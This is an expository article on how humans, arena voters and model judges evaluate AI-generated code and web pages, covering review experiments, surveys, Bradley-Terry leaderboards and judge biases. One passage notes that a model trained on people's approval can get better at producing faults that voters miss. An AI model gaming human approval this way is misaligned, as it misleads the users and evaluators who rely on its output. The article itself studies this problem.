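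To see what this means in practice, suppose a model writes 100 assertions and 20 of them are wrong. At the rates in the experiment, a reviewer would accept 59 good assertions and 10 bad ones, so the share of bad ones would fall only from 20% to about 15%. The reviewer would also throw out 21 good assertions. (People might become more or less suspicious when errors are rarer, so these numbers are only a rough guide.)

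Participants who caught an incorrect assertion took 123 seconds on average, while those who accepted one took 97. Neither years of experience nor skill in Python predicted accuracy. Kaufman and colleagues designed the experiment to study explanations and noticed the gap between correct and incorrect assertions only during early analysis. A replication by another team would be useful, but the gap is so large that it is unlikely to be due to chance.

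### A wrong assertion that looks right

The largest gap concerned a function called `common`. Its description asks for the "sorted unique common elements" of two lists, `l1` and `l2`. This is the incorrect assertion, with one variable name shortened. The function's result is `ret`:

```
assert ret == sorted([x for x in l1 if x in l2 and ret.count(x) == 1])
```

The code in brackets goes through the first list and builds a new one from the elements that pass two conditions. The assertion then sorts the new list and compares it with the function's result. Each important word in the description seems to have a counterpart in the code:

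| Word in the description | Counterpart in the assertion | What the code does |
|---|---|---|
| sorted | `sorted(...)` | Sorts the new list, as it should |
| common | `x in l2` | Keeps an element only if the second list has it too, as it should |
| unique | `ret.count(x) == 1` | Checks that the element occurs once in the function's result, but doesn't remove repeats from the new list |

The third row contains the error. For the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the function correctly returns [1], because 1 is the only common element. The assertion builds a new list from the elements of the first list that are also in the second list and occur once in the result. Both 1s meet these conditions and the 2 doesn't, so the new list is [1, 1]. This isn't equal to [1], so the assertion raises an error even though the function's answer is right.

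Only 10% of the participants who saw this assertion recognised it as incorrect, whereas 92% recognised the correct assertion for the same function as correct. Trying the examples in the function's description wouldn't have helped, because neither example has a repeated number in its first list, so the assertion passes both.

Kaufman and colleagues describe a similar error in an assertion for a function that checks whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given threshold. The assertion includes the condition `i != j`, which looks like the usual way to avoid comparing a number with itself. But `i` and `j` are the numbers themselves, not their positions in the list, so the assertion also skips pairs of equal numbers, which are as close as numbers can be. For this function, 17.6% of participants recognised the incorrect assertion.

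These percentages come from small groups, since each assertion received only about 14 judgements on average. People also failed to recognise some correct assertions. For a function about matching parentheses, 82.4% recognised the incorrect assertion as incorrect, but only 18.2% recognised the correct one as correct.

To learn how people reach their verdicts, the researchers asked ten more developers to think aloud while judging five assertions each. The developers often compared an assertion with its description part by part. This works well when a requirement is missing, and one participant immediately saw that an assertion didn't check that the numbers were integers. The strategy works badly for `common`, where the assertion has a part for every requirement but one of those parts does the wrong thing.

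A single counterexample is enough to prove an assertion wrong, but the developers mostly looked for one after they had become suspicious. They worked through a failing example in 18 of the 29 cases in which they judged an assertion to be wrong, and in 14 of those 18 they were confirming an earlier impression. Developers may never test an assertion this way if it doesn't make them suspicious.

### Comments, reviews and labels

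Most participants in the main experiment also saw a plain-English comment explaining the assertion. Some comments matched the assertion exactly. Others were stricter than the assertion, left out one of its conditions, or did both. On average, comments didn't improve accuracy, even when they were exact. Participants spent about 115 seconds on an assertion with an exact comment and 94 seconds on one without a comment.

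Incomplete comments did the most harm. Accuracy fell from 62.7% with no comment to 54.3% with an incomplete one, while average confidence rose from 3.99 to 4.25. The rise in confidence is small but fairly well established. The drop in accuracy is less certain, because it was statistically significant only in comparison with exact comments, and only narrowly (p = 0.037, in a study that tested several effects without correcting for their number).

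Reviews written by a language model have similar limits. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), a paper on automated code review, cites an experiment in which expert developers received such reviews. The reviews changed where the developers looked and helped them find a larger number of minor problems, but not of serious ones. The developers also didn't save time or become more confident.

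Telling people that a model wrote the code makes them look at it for longer, but apparently not more closely. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four Python files. Human programmers wrote all of the code, but some passages were labelled as the work of an AI tool. Participants spent up to 60% longer looking at the labelled passages when the code was complex. Their eye movements, which get shorter when people read in detail, stayed the same length. The files contained deliberate faults, but the researchers didn't count how many each person found, so the study doesn't show whether the extra time helped.

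The assertion experiment also has limits. A single line can describe most of what a HumanEval function does, which isn't true of a game or a web shop. Kaufman and colleagues expect people to do worse on larger programs, but they didn't test this. The assertions came from models that are now several generations old. Newer models make fewer mistakes of this kind, and the mistakes that remain could be harder to spot or just different. The researchers excluded trivial assertions and those with syntax errors, so the results apply only to plausible mistakes.

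### Business users who knew there were mistakes

Many people who use generated code can't read it. *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (Virk and Liu, 2025) tested ten professionals in marketing, sales and business development, none of whom had worked in programming or data science. The participants assessed eight analyses of 27 weeks of sales and marketing data from a fictional television maker. A Llama 3.1 model had written and run the code for each analysis, then described its methods and results in plain language. Participants saw only the description, which the researchers had corrected wherever it didn't match the code.

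The researchers took several steps to encourage participants to be careful. Every task included a highlighted warning that the AI often makes mistakes, some of them hard to notice. Participants had to restate the method in their own words before listing its shortcomings. They received $8 for taking part, and the three who did best received another $6.

Even so, no flaw was one that participants caught consistently. Many came up in only one person's answers, and everyone missed some of those that could lead to a bad business decision. The table gives four examples:

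| Task | Flaw in the analysis | Knowledge needed to see it | Who found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the best price between $800 and $1,200 | It tried only $1,000 | None, only careful reading | 5 of 10 |
| Choose advertising and other settings that maximise sales | It never went beyond levels the company had already tried | None, only careful reading | Nobody |
| Explain sudden peaks in sales | It ignored holidays and seasons | Marketing | A minority |
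| Add factors that help predict sales | It left out useful factors, such as the delayed effect of advertising | Marketing and some statistics | Nobody |

The task gives a range of prices, but the description mentions only one. Noticing this first flaw takes no technical knowledge, yet half of the group missed it. Technical language didn't always stop people either, since nearly three quarters of the flaws they found involved technical content. They were better at spotting errors in the description than omissions. Some of their objections were mistaken. For example, one participant thought that more of the data should go to testing a prediction model than to training it.

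In a second survey, Virk and Liu gave 18 new participants the same tasks in a clearer format. Half of each person's descriptions broke the method into numbered steps. The other half also listed two alternatives for each step, such as a different way to measure the error of a prediction. With numbered steps alone, 8 of 9 people noticed that the analysis had tried only one price, compared with 5 of 10 in the first survey. When alternatives were added, only 4 of 9 noticed. The steps seem to have helped, but the groups are tiny. If the format made no difference, the steps-only group and the first survey would still differ by at least this much about one time in seven.

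The alternatives had a mixed effect. On four of the eight tasks, people who saw them found clearly more flaws than the other groups, although these flaws had little to do with the alternatives. On three others, they found fewer than people who saw only the steps. Virk and Liu suggest that alternatives can encourage critical thinking but can overwhelm people if too technical. Several participants wanted charts and concrete results instead of descriptions of methods. These might suit them better, but a chart can only expose a flaw that changes the chart in a recognisable way.

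### What people say they do

Apart from experiments, most of the evidence comes from surveys. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (Latif, Raihan et al., 2026) surveyed 116 people in Bangladesh who use AI tools to write code, most of them software developers. In the survey, 25% said they read every line thoroughly before running the code, 44.8% said they read it but expect to miss subtle errors, and 30.2% said they skim it or run it immediately. All but one had at some point accepted code that later turned out to contain a subtle bug.

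The 99.1% figure sounds worse than it is because it counts developers rather than pieces of code. A developer who accepted one bad change in a thousand counts the same as one who accepts them every week. The figure also includes only bugs that someone eventually found. Still, it shows that reading every line isn't a complete defence, because at least 28 of the 29 people who said they do so had also accepted a bug.

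Survey results also differ on how many people read the code. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) cites an earlier study in which 75% of participants said they read every line of AI-generated code, three times the share in the Bangladesh survey. The difference could come from the people surveyed, the tools or the wording of the question. Both figures are self-reported, so neither shows what people actually read.

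O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026), in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, asked researchers, mostly at American universities, to describe one recent task and how they had decided that the AI's output was acceptable. They analysed 506 accounts from the summer of 2025. Here are their results beside those from Bangladesh:

| Way of checking | Latif and colleagues | O'Brien and colleagues |
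|---|---|---|
| Running the code | 73.3% | 52.8% |
| Reading it or tracing its logic | 66.4% | 19.4% |
| Automated tests | 26.7% | 2.8% |
| Review by another person | 20.7% | 2.0% |

The columns aren't directly comparable, because the developers ticked methods on a list, while the researchers wrote freely about a single task and may have left out checks that seemed obvious. But running the code ranks first in both, and few people in either group report writing tests or having someone else read the code.

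Of the researchers, 22.5% also described looking at the output, and 16.2% described looking at a plot. Some took the plot itself as proof that it was correct, and one called it "literally visually validated". Colours and labels can be checked by looking. But if a program counts missing measurements as zeros, some bars in a chart will be too short, and the chart will still look as tidy as the correct one. Researchers who had asked for help with plots were more confident than others in their ability to evaluate the output (4.32 compared with 4.07 on a five-point scale).

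People's confidence in their evaluation wasn't reliably related to how they had checked. Those who reported several methods weren't noticeably more confident than those who reported one. Confidence rose with trust in the tool and with confidence in doing the task alone. This fits the assertion experiment, where confident participants were no more likely to be right. A reviewer's confidence is therefore a poor guide to whether the code needs another look.

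Experience seems to affect how much checking people report. In *From Prompting to Verification*, Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (2026) surveyed 162 people who create software mainly by prompting, divided equally among professional developers, novices and people without programming training. All three groups had similar views of the code's weaknesses, including that it can look correct while hiding deeper problems. But about 45% of the professionals said they always check the code before using it, and only the group without training included people who never do. In Bangladesh, about half of the developers with eight or more years of experience reported reading every line, compared with roughly a tenth of those with less.

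These answers don't necessarily mean that experienced people catch more errors. Kaufman and colleagues measured accuracy in the assertion experiment and found no detectable difference by experience. Experienced developers may have an advantage in large programs that doesn't show up in short functions, or they may read more without finding more errors. The surveys can't show which explanation is right. Määttä, Arif and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Do Software Professionals Evaluate AI-Generated Code?* that the field still lacks a theory of how professionals judge generated code, and they plan to build one from interviews.

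### Errors that leave the surface intact

The experiments and the surveys both suggest that people rely on what they can see when they check generated code. They compare the words of an assertion with those of the description, or look at the screen of a running program. In either case, they can miss an error if every expected word or button is there.

In an example from *FlowCheck* (Vir, Chilton and colleagues, 2026), a web shop customer enters the promotional code SAVE20 and sees the message "Discount applied!" If the goods cost $100, the program multiplies that total by 0.8 and gets $80, but it neither saves nor displays the new total, so the customer still owes $100. A separate line of code prints the message whether or not the total has been reduced, so someone who tests the feature by looking for confirmation will see it despite the error.

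To see how often such faults occur, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V3 and Lovable, a commercial app builder, each create four applications in four stages. They wrote down what each application should do before any code was generated, then checked the results by hand. They found 23 distinct failures, with at least one in every application and from every system. In all three image galleries, clicking a thumbnail opened a different picture. The galleries also stored a user's favourites by position instead of by image, so after the page reloaded, the wrong pictures were marked as favourites.

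Some of these failures are harder to notice than others. Anyone who clicks on a few pictures will probably notice that the wrong ones open, but the fault in the favourites appears only after a reload. Vir and colleagues identified kinds of error but didn't ask ordinary users to look for them, so their results don't measure how many people would miss them. Users who vote on finished web pages can miss the same kinds of error, and a model trained on people's approval can become better at producing them.

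Latif and colleagues collected real cases through a survey and by observing and interviewing 14 developers who built an application. One survey respondent described a fix that silently disabled input validation. In a case from one of the 14 developers, the server and the web page stopped using the same data format. Neither fault caused a crash, and both could go unnoticed in a quick demonstration. Another survey respondent had merged a change after only skimming it because the model had confidently listed all the special cases that the change supposedly handled.

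### Evidence that careful checking helps

In the same study, the people who caught such failures had read the code. The more carefully survey respondents said they read generated code, the less often they reported accepting code that later turned out to have a bug (a rank correlation of −0.53). Careful readers were also less likely to say they accept code because it looks right (−0.68).

This is a correlation between answers by the same people, and it doesn't show that reading prevents bugs. Latif and colleagues point out that general conscientiousness could explain part of it, since conscientious people may read more and also write better requests. People who see themselves as careful may also remember fewer failures. There could also be a bias in the other direction, because someone who never looks at the code again may never learn about its bugs, which would make careless reading seem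 safer than it is.

The think-aloud sessions are another reason not to be too pessimistic. The ten developers judged 39 of their 50 assertions correctly, even though three of the five functions were those with the largest gaps in the main experiment. Having to explain each step may have made them more careful. They did worst when they relied on intuition, which played a part in 12 judgements, 7 of them wrong. But ten people and five functions are too few to show that reasoning aloud improves code review.

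People may also do better when they can work on the code instead of giving a single verdict. *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026) studied 917 students who solved short programming problems with an AI assistant. The assistant's code contained some bugs made by the model and others planted by the researchers, which were mostly small changes that resembled common mistakes. Of the 2,636 sessions, 89.57% ended in success. Students could get rid of a bug by asking for new code without finding out what was wrong, so this figure isn't a detection rate. The exercises were also small, so students could tell when a program was right much more easily than the owner of a web shop can with the shop's code.

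## User votes between two outputs

The people in those studies had to decide whether a single piece of code or analysis was right, and they often missed its errors. Voters on public sites have an easier task that anyone can do, which is to choose the better of two outputs. The company Arena, formerly LMArena, runs one such site for web pages, Code Arena, and uses the votes to rank models on a leaderboard. Arena (2026) counted 391,241 votes on 90 models by 19 June 2026.

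### One request, two pages, one vote

A user types a request such as "Build a markdown editor with dark mode." The site sends it to two models without revealing their names. Each model plans the work and writes the files, while the site logs every step. The user then tries both pages and votes. Arena says voters weigh how well the application works, how easy it is to use, how closely it follows the request and how well it is designed. Each vote combines these judgments into one choice, so it doesn't show what decided it.

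Epoch AI's *Text Arena (Coding)* notes that WebDev Arena, the site's first version, showed users applications even when they had errors. Arena reported that 26% of the votes there were ties. In 18% of all votes, the user called both pages bad, often because a software package was missing or the code didn't compile. If the two figures cover the same votes, users called both pages bad in more than two thirds of the ties.

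A large share of these votes came from people who had used a sample request from the main screen instead of writing their own. Removing repeated requests reduced the votes from 103,096 to 61,473, but only a few models changed places, so the samples hardly affected the ranking. Still, someone who clicks on an example may care less about the result than someone who needs the page.

When Arena rebuilt the site as Code Arena, it started a new leaderboard without the old votes. Models on the new site work in several steps and can edit their own files, so votes there don't measure the same thing as the old ones.

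### From votes to scores

A simple count of wins would be unfair, because winning 60% of the votes against weak opponents is easier than doing so against strong ones. Arena therefore uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method for paired comparisons. It gives each model a single score, R, and the difference between two scores determines how often one model should beat the other:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

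The 10 and the 400 are conventions from chess Elo ratings and only set the size of a point. LMArena's *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* uses a more general form of the same S-shaped curve, in which several parts of a system can each add to its score.

If model A leads by 50 points, the exponent is −50/400, or −0.125. Ten to that power is 0.75, and 1/1.75 is 0.571, so A should win about 57% of the comparisons. Other leads work out as follows:

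| Lead in points | Expected share of wins |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 50 | 57% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |

On the June leaderboard, Claude Fable 5 had 1654 points and GLM-5.2 had 1593. A 61-point lead means winning about 59% of comparisons, so users would still prefer GLM's page in roughly two out of five.

A program finds the scores that make the recorded votes most probable by adjusting all the scores to minimize a total penalty. Each vote adds a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability that the current scores gave to the actual winner. If a model with a 50-point lead wins, the penalty is 0.56, and if it loses, the penalty is 0.85. LMArena's *Arena-Rank* is the public version of the code behind the leaderboards.

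Fitting one score per model to the votes produces a compromise when models have different strengths. Suppose users compare each pair of three models 100 times. A beats B 60 times and B beats C 60 times, but A beats C only 55 times. The best-fitting scores put A 35 points above B, and B 35 points above C. These scores predict that A beats B about 55% of the time and C about 60% of the time, but the actual rates were 60% and 55%. A single score per model can't show that C does unusually well against A.

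Models have uneven strengths. On WebDev Arena, Gemini 2.0 Flash ranked near the bottom for games but did much better on other requests. Games made up 12.1% of the requests, and if more people had asked for them, the model's overall score would probably have been lower.

Scores also depend on how a site runs the models. WebDev Arena normally required models to answer in a fixed data format. When Arena removed this requirement in a test, scores rose by 13 to 89 points, depending on the model. A model that gained 89 points would beat its restricted version about 62% of the time.

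Each score has a confidence interval, which Arena uses to work out the best and worst rank a model could have. On LMArena's *WebDev Leaderboard* (2026) of 9 January, the leading model had 1511 points, plus or minus 10. The runner-up had 1481, plus or minus 17, based on only 1,647 votes. The intervals don't overlap, so first place was clear, but the runner-up's true rank could have been anywhere from second to fifth. More votes narrow the intervals even if all voters overlook the same faults.

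### Experts judge the same pages again

Li and colleagues checked how much experts agree with such votes. They took requests and votes from WebDev Arena, removed unclear requests and pages that didn't load, and gave 100 of the remaining pairs to two experts, who judged working copies of the pages. In another test, two annotators judged 50 pairs using a rubric, a written list of criteria.

| Who is compared | Agreement with ties counted | Agreement without ties |
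|---|---|---|
| Experts and the original users | 53.0% | 77.4% |
| The two experts with each other | 65.0% | 91.3% |
| Two annotators with a rubric | 92.0% | 95.5% |

The 53.0% agreement between experts and users is only 20 points above the 33% that chance would produce if the three answers (first page, second page, tie) were equally common. But if "without ties" leaves out every pair that either side called a tie, most of the 47 mismatches involved a tie. Experts and users agreed on 77.4% of the pairs where both picked a winner, and since there were only 53 matches in total, there can be at most 68 such pairs. They therefore chose opposite winners in no more than about 15 of the 100 pairs, and in at least 32 pairs one side called a tie while the other picked a winner. With a sample this small, the 53.0% could also easily be off by ten points in either direction.

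One explanation for the remaining gap is that some users voted carelessly. By a rough calculation, about a third of the votes would have to be careless to bring agreement down to 77.4%. This assumes that careful users match an expert as often as a second expert does (91.3% without ties) and that careless users pick a page at random. A third is a lot, but it's possible on a site where many people were trying out a sample request.

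The other explanation is that users wanted something the experts couldn't know. Requests on these sites leave a lot unspecified. In *WebCraftBench*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) collected 369 requests from a company's internal copy of Code Arena. Half were no longer than 105 characters, and annotators judged 63.4% less than fully specified. Someone who asks for "a book review page" may have a particular layout in mind, but an expert sees only the request.

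Li and colleagues arranged the rubric as a tree of yes-or-no tests covering the intention of the request, the appearance of the page and its behaviour. The rubric fixes the criteria, so two people who use it will tend to agree, even if it omits the feature that the user cared about most. The 92.0% measures agreement between annotators and doesn't show whether they had come closer to the users' opinions.

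There may also be a technical reason, because Li and colleagues ran the pages again in their own environment, where a page that had failed for a user might have worked for the experts. Asking the original users to judge the same pages twice would help separate these explanations. Carelessness would be more likely if users often contradicted their own votes, whereas repeated votes against the experts would suggest a real difference in taste.

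Li and colleagues treated the votes as unreliable and had experts relabel the rest of their benchmark using rubrics written by a language model. They then tested model judges by measuring their agreement with these experts rather than with the people who had made the requests.

### Which votes become data

Researchers at Arena and several universities kept the users' votes but removed those they trusted least. Chi, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-as-a-Judge*, built a set of 6,858 pairs from Code Arena this way. Each of their rules also removes something useful:

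| Pairs they kept | Likely purpose | What else it removes |
|---|---|---|
| The user chose a winner | A clear label for each pair | Pairs in which both pages were equally good or equally bad |
| Both pages built successfully | Working pages to compare | The most obvious failures |
| The outputs differed by at least 5% of their characters | No near-duplicates | Pairs in which one small change decided the vote |
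| The user spent at least 60 seconds on the pages | No careless votes | Quick votes against a page that was plainly worse |
| The user spent no more than 10 minutes on them | No forgotten browser tabs | The most thorough tests |
| Both pages used React, a common library for building web pages | One technical format | Pages built any other way |

Removing ties probably has the largest effect. At WebDev Arena's rates, 1,000 votes would include 260 ties, and in 180 of these the user would have called both pages bad. The remaining 740 votes would not show how often both models fail. They would also be easier to predict, because each has a clear winner. The minimum time may make votes harder to predict, because it removes some cases in which the better page was obvious at a glance.

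Bradley-Terry scores on the leaderboard depend only on which models beat which, so they could stay the same if every model's pages became equally worse. Voters can mark two pages as "both bad", but in one of its analyses of WebDev Arena, Arena counted every tie as half a win for each model, so a tie between two useless pages had the same effect as a tie between two excellent ones.

Sixty seconds is also enough time to look at a page but often not enough to test it, so a voter could easily believe the false "Discount applied!" message in the web shop described earlier.

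### Attractive pages that don't work

*The Verification Horizon* reports that a good rubric makes human raters agree more, partly by reducing their tendency to prefer pages that look impressive but don't work. The Qwen Team mentions this tendency in passing and doesn't report how common it is. Chi and colleagues also say that an application can look better than the alternative but be broken, and they don't count such cases either.

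This kind of mistake requires an output's looks and function to differ in quality, and there is better evidence that they often do. Liu and colleagues had 17 models build applications, then used model judges to score each application's appearance from up to five screenshots and its usability from a record of an automated tester using it. The correlation between the two scores was 0.85 across models but only 0.36 across individual applications.

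The figures are compatible because strong models tend to do better on both looks and usability, and averaging over hundreds of applications removes most of the variation between individual pages. A voter, however, sees individual pages. If the scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.36 means that the better-looking of two applications is also the more usable one about 62% of the time, so a voter who went by looks alone would choose the less usable one about 38% of the time. Random errors by the model judges would lower the measured correlation, so the true share may be somewhat higher than 62%.

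*WebGen-R1* (2026), a paper on training a model to build websites, found a similar split between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest for function but not for design. In the same tests, larger models improved more readily in design than in function. If that continues, voters will more often have to choose between two pages that both look good, and differences in function will be harder to see.

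None of this shows that people vote for the broken page, and the high share of "both bad" votes on WebDev Arena suggests that they penalise failures they can see. People also find subtler faults when they have a reason to keep using an application. In a separate collection of 67 game projects, where users sent an AI agent 828 messages, Chi and colleagues turned the users' complaints into 323 requirements that the games had failed to meet. Those users were building a game over many rounds, whereas a voter may never open the pages again.

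A direct test would need votes on pages with known faults, much like the experiment with correct and incorrect assertions. Researchers could break one function of a working page without changing its appearance, then count how many people still preferred it to a plainer page that worked. Leaderboard results can't replace such a test. The ranking of 17 models in *WebCraftBench* has a correlation of 0.89 with Code Arena's, but strong models are usually better at both design and function, so voters who cared only about looks could produce much the same ranking.

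### Separate questions about drawings

The reasons for a preference are easier to separate for drawings, because a person can judge the whole picture at once. In *Beyond Image Preferences*, the crowdsourcing company Rapidata had more than 150,000 people rate pixel pictures separately for style, coherence and match with the prompt, producing 1.5 million annotations.

Rapidata and Yupp, a site where people compare AI models, took a similar approach to SVG. Their collection has about 1.36 million responses to drawings by 30 models. People answered separate questions about how well the drawings matched the prompt, their coherence and overall preference.

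Suppose a prompt asks for a red ball to the left of a blue box. One model draws this plainly, and another draws a more attractive picture with the ball on the right. If users cast a single vote, the second drawing might win, and a leaderboard would record only that win. If they vote separately on prompt match and preference, the first drawing can win on match while the second wins on preference. An evaluator can then fit a Bradley-Terry ranking to the votes on each question and see which models do well because they follow the prompt and which because their drawings are attractive. *Pick-a-Pic*, which collected only preferences, contains pairs in which the winner looks better but matches the prompt less well.

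Answers to separate questions may not be independent. A person who likes a drawing may also overrate how well it matches the request, especially when the questions come one after the other. If the three rankings were nearly the same, the best models could be good in all three respects, or people could have based all three answers on one overall impression.

People often disagree even when they are judging only looks. In *Beauty in the Eye of AI* (2026), people chose the best of eight drawings of the same network of points and lines. On average, any two people chose the same drawing 38.34% of the time. That is about three times the 12.5% expected from guessing, so their tastes clearly had something in common.

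### Different users, different winners

A leaderboard averages over such differences, but people choosing a model for their own work often test it informally. Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026), in *From Feelings to Metrics*, call this "vibe-testing" and surveyed 51 people, nearly all AI experts or other technical users. Most respondents (82%) had tested models this way, usually with tasks from their own work or by comparing outputs side by side. Correctness was the most common criterion (92%), followed by clarity (59%) and how well the output fitted into their work (41%). Most (86%) had found that a model felt very different from what its benchmark scores suggested.

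The researchers also analysed 40 public comparisons from blogs, forums, news articles and videos. They concluded that users personalise both what they ask and how they judge the answer. To see whether this changes the winner, they wrote profiles of four kinds of user, from a beginner to an advanced programmer. A language model rewrote short programming exercises to suit each profile, and model judges compared the answers from that user's point of view. As a control, the judges also compared answers to exercises that were reworded but not adapted to the user.

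Here is how often GPT-5.1 beat GPT-OSS-20B, a much smaller model:

| Exercises | Beginner | Intermediate | Researcher | Advanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 3% | 1% | 8% | 91% |
| Adapted to the user | 77% | 55% | 43% | 58% |
| Reworded as a control | 6% | 2% | 10% | 93% |

In the first row, only the judge's point of view changes and the exercises stay the same, yet GPT-5.1 goes from losing almost every comparison to winning almost all of them. Adapting the exercises reverses the result for beginners and intermediate users. The control results stay close to the original ones, so the change comes from fitting the request to the user rather than from rewording in general.

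On a voting site, differences this large would make the ranking depend on who votes. With the original exercises, if 80% of voters were advanced programmers and 20% beginners, GPT-5.1 would win 73% of the votes and lead by about 176 points. If the proportions were reversed, it would win 21% and trail by about 234 points.

The effect is probably smaller among real users. Itzhak and colleagues used model judges to play the users, and win rates as low as 1% suggest that a judge based almost every choice on one feature of the answers, such as the amount of explanation. Some real beginners want every step explained, while others only want code they can paste.

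## Model judges that read code and screenshots

Developers often use language models as judges because the models can compare thousands of outputs without waiting for real users to vote. The simplest model judge reads the request and the code, looks at a screenshot if it can process images, and returns a choice or a score without ever operating the application. Li and colleagues tested 17 such judges on pairs of web pages from WebDev Arena and compared their verdicts with labels that experts had assigned using rubrics.

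### From request to verdict

Each judge received the user's request, the page's source code and a screenshot of the page as it first loads. Models that can't process pictures received only the text. The judges either scored one page at a time or saw both pages of a pair in the same prompt. Li and colleagues asked for the verdict in three ways:

| Method | What the judge returns | How a program finds the winner |
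|---|---|---|
| Direct question | A reason and an answer: page A, page B or a tie | It takes the answer as it stands |
| Five-point scale | A score from 1 to 5 on each of 13 criteria, such as core functions, layout and readable code | It adds up the scores, and a lead of more than 1 point wins |
| Rubric | For one page, pass or fail on each item. For a pair, the better page on each item | It compares the weighted shares of items passed or won |

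The rubrics have about 30 items on average: 3.6 about the purpose of the page, 15.6 about its visible elements and 10.6 about its behaviour. For a single page, the program works out the share of items passed in each group and combines the three shares:

score = 1 × purpose + 3 × visible elements + 2 × behaviour

A perfect page gets 6. On an average rubric, a missing visible element lowers the score by 3/15.6, or 0.19 points, and a function that doesn't work lowers it by 2/10.6, which is also 0.19. A missing subtitle therefore lowers the score about as much as a broken submit button. Under the experts' guidelines, working functions generally matter more than looks, so the formula doesn't quite match the labels it is supposed to predict.

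### Agreement with experts

The best judge, GPT-4.1, agreed with the expert labels on 70.3% of the 654 pairs, and Claude Sonnet 4 agreed on 70.2%. Human experts reached 84.6%. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so current judges may do better.

Ties account for much of the difference. The expert labels include 109 ties, and on the other 545 pairs GPT-4.1 agreed with the experts 83.5% of the time. It gave 455 correct verdicts on those pairs and 460 on all 654, so it apparently recognised only 5 of the 109 ties. The scoring rule makes ties rare because it requires the two pages' totals, which can range from 13 to 65, to be within one point of each other. Li and colleagues don't report how well the human experts did without ties, so it isn't clear how far the models trail people when one page is better.

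Judges did better when they saw both pages together than when they scored them one at a time. Li and colleagues report an average advantage of over 8 percentage points, though their printed results for the 17 models give about 10. To score a single page, a judge needs a stable idea of what deserves a 3 or a 4, but to compare two pages, it only has to find the difference. Models also agreed with one another on more than 75% of verdicts in most pairwise comparisons, but typically on only 50% to 65% when they scored pages one at a time.

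A rubric of yes-or-no items makes up for part of the weakness of grading pages one at a time. When GPT-4o graded pages this way, replacing the five-point scale with the rubric raised its agreement from 63.9% to 74.9%, excluding ties. In pairwise comparison, the same change made almost no difference (80.4% with the scale, 80.2% with the rubric). Claude Sonnet 4 did about as well in pairwise comparison without any criteria as it did with the five-point scale.

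The judges relied more on code than on screenshots. These are GPT-4.1's agreement rates with ties included:

| What GPT-4.1 received | One page at a time | Both pages together |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshot only | 54.6% | 60.6% |
| Code only | 62.7% | 69.6% |
| Code and screenshot | 60.9% | 70.3% |

A screenshot of the opening screen helps so little probably because it can't show what happens after a click. For still drawings, the image helps more than the code, as the trained scorer's results in *SVGEval* showed.

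The number of separate scores also matters when a judge grades pages one at a time. In *Vision-Guided Iterative Refinement for Frontend Code Generation* (2026), a judge that scored several aspects of a page agreed with WebDev Arena voters 43.3% more often than one that gave a single overall score. The test used 200 pairs with a clear human preference and counted equal scores as draws. A single coarse score produces more draws, as happened with Liang and colleagues' grader on drawings, so part of the gain may come from breaking ties rather than from detecting more detail in the pages.

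Newer judges do well when the difference between two outputs is clear. *BlenderWorld* (2026), a test of 3D objects and scenes that models build from real-world references, compares the verdicts of three recent judges with the majority verdict of three human reviewers. A pair counts as close if the judges' average scores for the two outputs differ by less than 10 points.

| Judge | All 147 pairs | 70 close pairs |
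|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-terra | 83.0% | 68.6% |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 77.6% | 58.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 76.9% | 55.7% |

If all the close pairs are among the 147, each judge was right on about 95% of the remaining 77. The judges are nearly equal on those 77 and differ only on the close pairs. An overall agreement rate therefore depends heavily on how many close pairs a test contains, and a test that compares two models of similar strength will contain many.

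### Preferring a position

A judge's verdict can change when the two outputs swap places. When Li and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 directly which page was better and then reversed the order, its verdicts were inconsistent on 16.7% of the pairs. It favoured whichever page came second on 15.8% and whichever came first on 0.9%. DeepSeek-V3 favoured the first page more often, on 11.6% of the pairs, and the second on 4.3%. The prompts for the five-point scale and the rubric told judges to ignore the order, but judges using the scale still showed the bias.

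The order of the two pages changed judges' verdicts even on pairs in which experts saw a winner. The pairs with contradictory verdicts contained no larger share of ties than of wins or losses.

The usual remedy is to ask twice, once in each order, and record a tie if the answers differ. GPT-4.1's agreement barely changed with the direct question, from 68.7% to 68.8%, and fell from 70.3% to 68.3% with the five-point scale, presumably because the rule turns many correct verdicts into ties. Swapping the order is still important for a fair ranking. If a benchmark always put a new model second, then at GPT-4.1's rates that model would win about 57% of comparisons against an equally good one, which is a lead of roughly 50 points on the leaderboard scale described earlier.

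Models fine-tuned as judges are still affected by the order in which they see outputs. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) measures the gap between ordinary accuracy and accuracy that takes this order into account. The gap was 8% to 24% for general models and 10% to 45% for models fine-tuned as judges. Reward models had no gap because they score each output separately.

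*ChartJudgeBench* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,003 pairs of charts in which one chart has a single fault, such as a wrong colour, a stretched axis or overlapping text. A judge compares each pair in both orders and gets credit only if it picks the better chart both times. Random guessing would score 25%, and always choosing the same position would score 0%.

Gemini 3 Pro scored 95.0%, GPT-5.2 79.7% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 53.6%. DeepSeek-VL, a small open model, chose the first chart 99.9% of the time and scored 0.2%. Claude chose the two positions almost equally often (49.9% and 50.1%) but failed nearly half of the pairs, so an even split doesn't prove that a judge is reliable. Gemini 3 Pro also wrote the faulty versions, which may partly explain its lead. Human annotators then removed unclear cases.

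### Rejecting a feature with another name

Model judges can be too literal. One rubric in Li and colleagues' test asked for a row in which users could rate a "Demonstration" with stars. The page had a row that did this, but it was labelled "Presentation". A human evaluator accepted it, but a model judge rejected it even though the instructions said that differently worded features should count.

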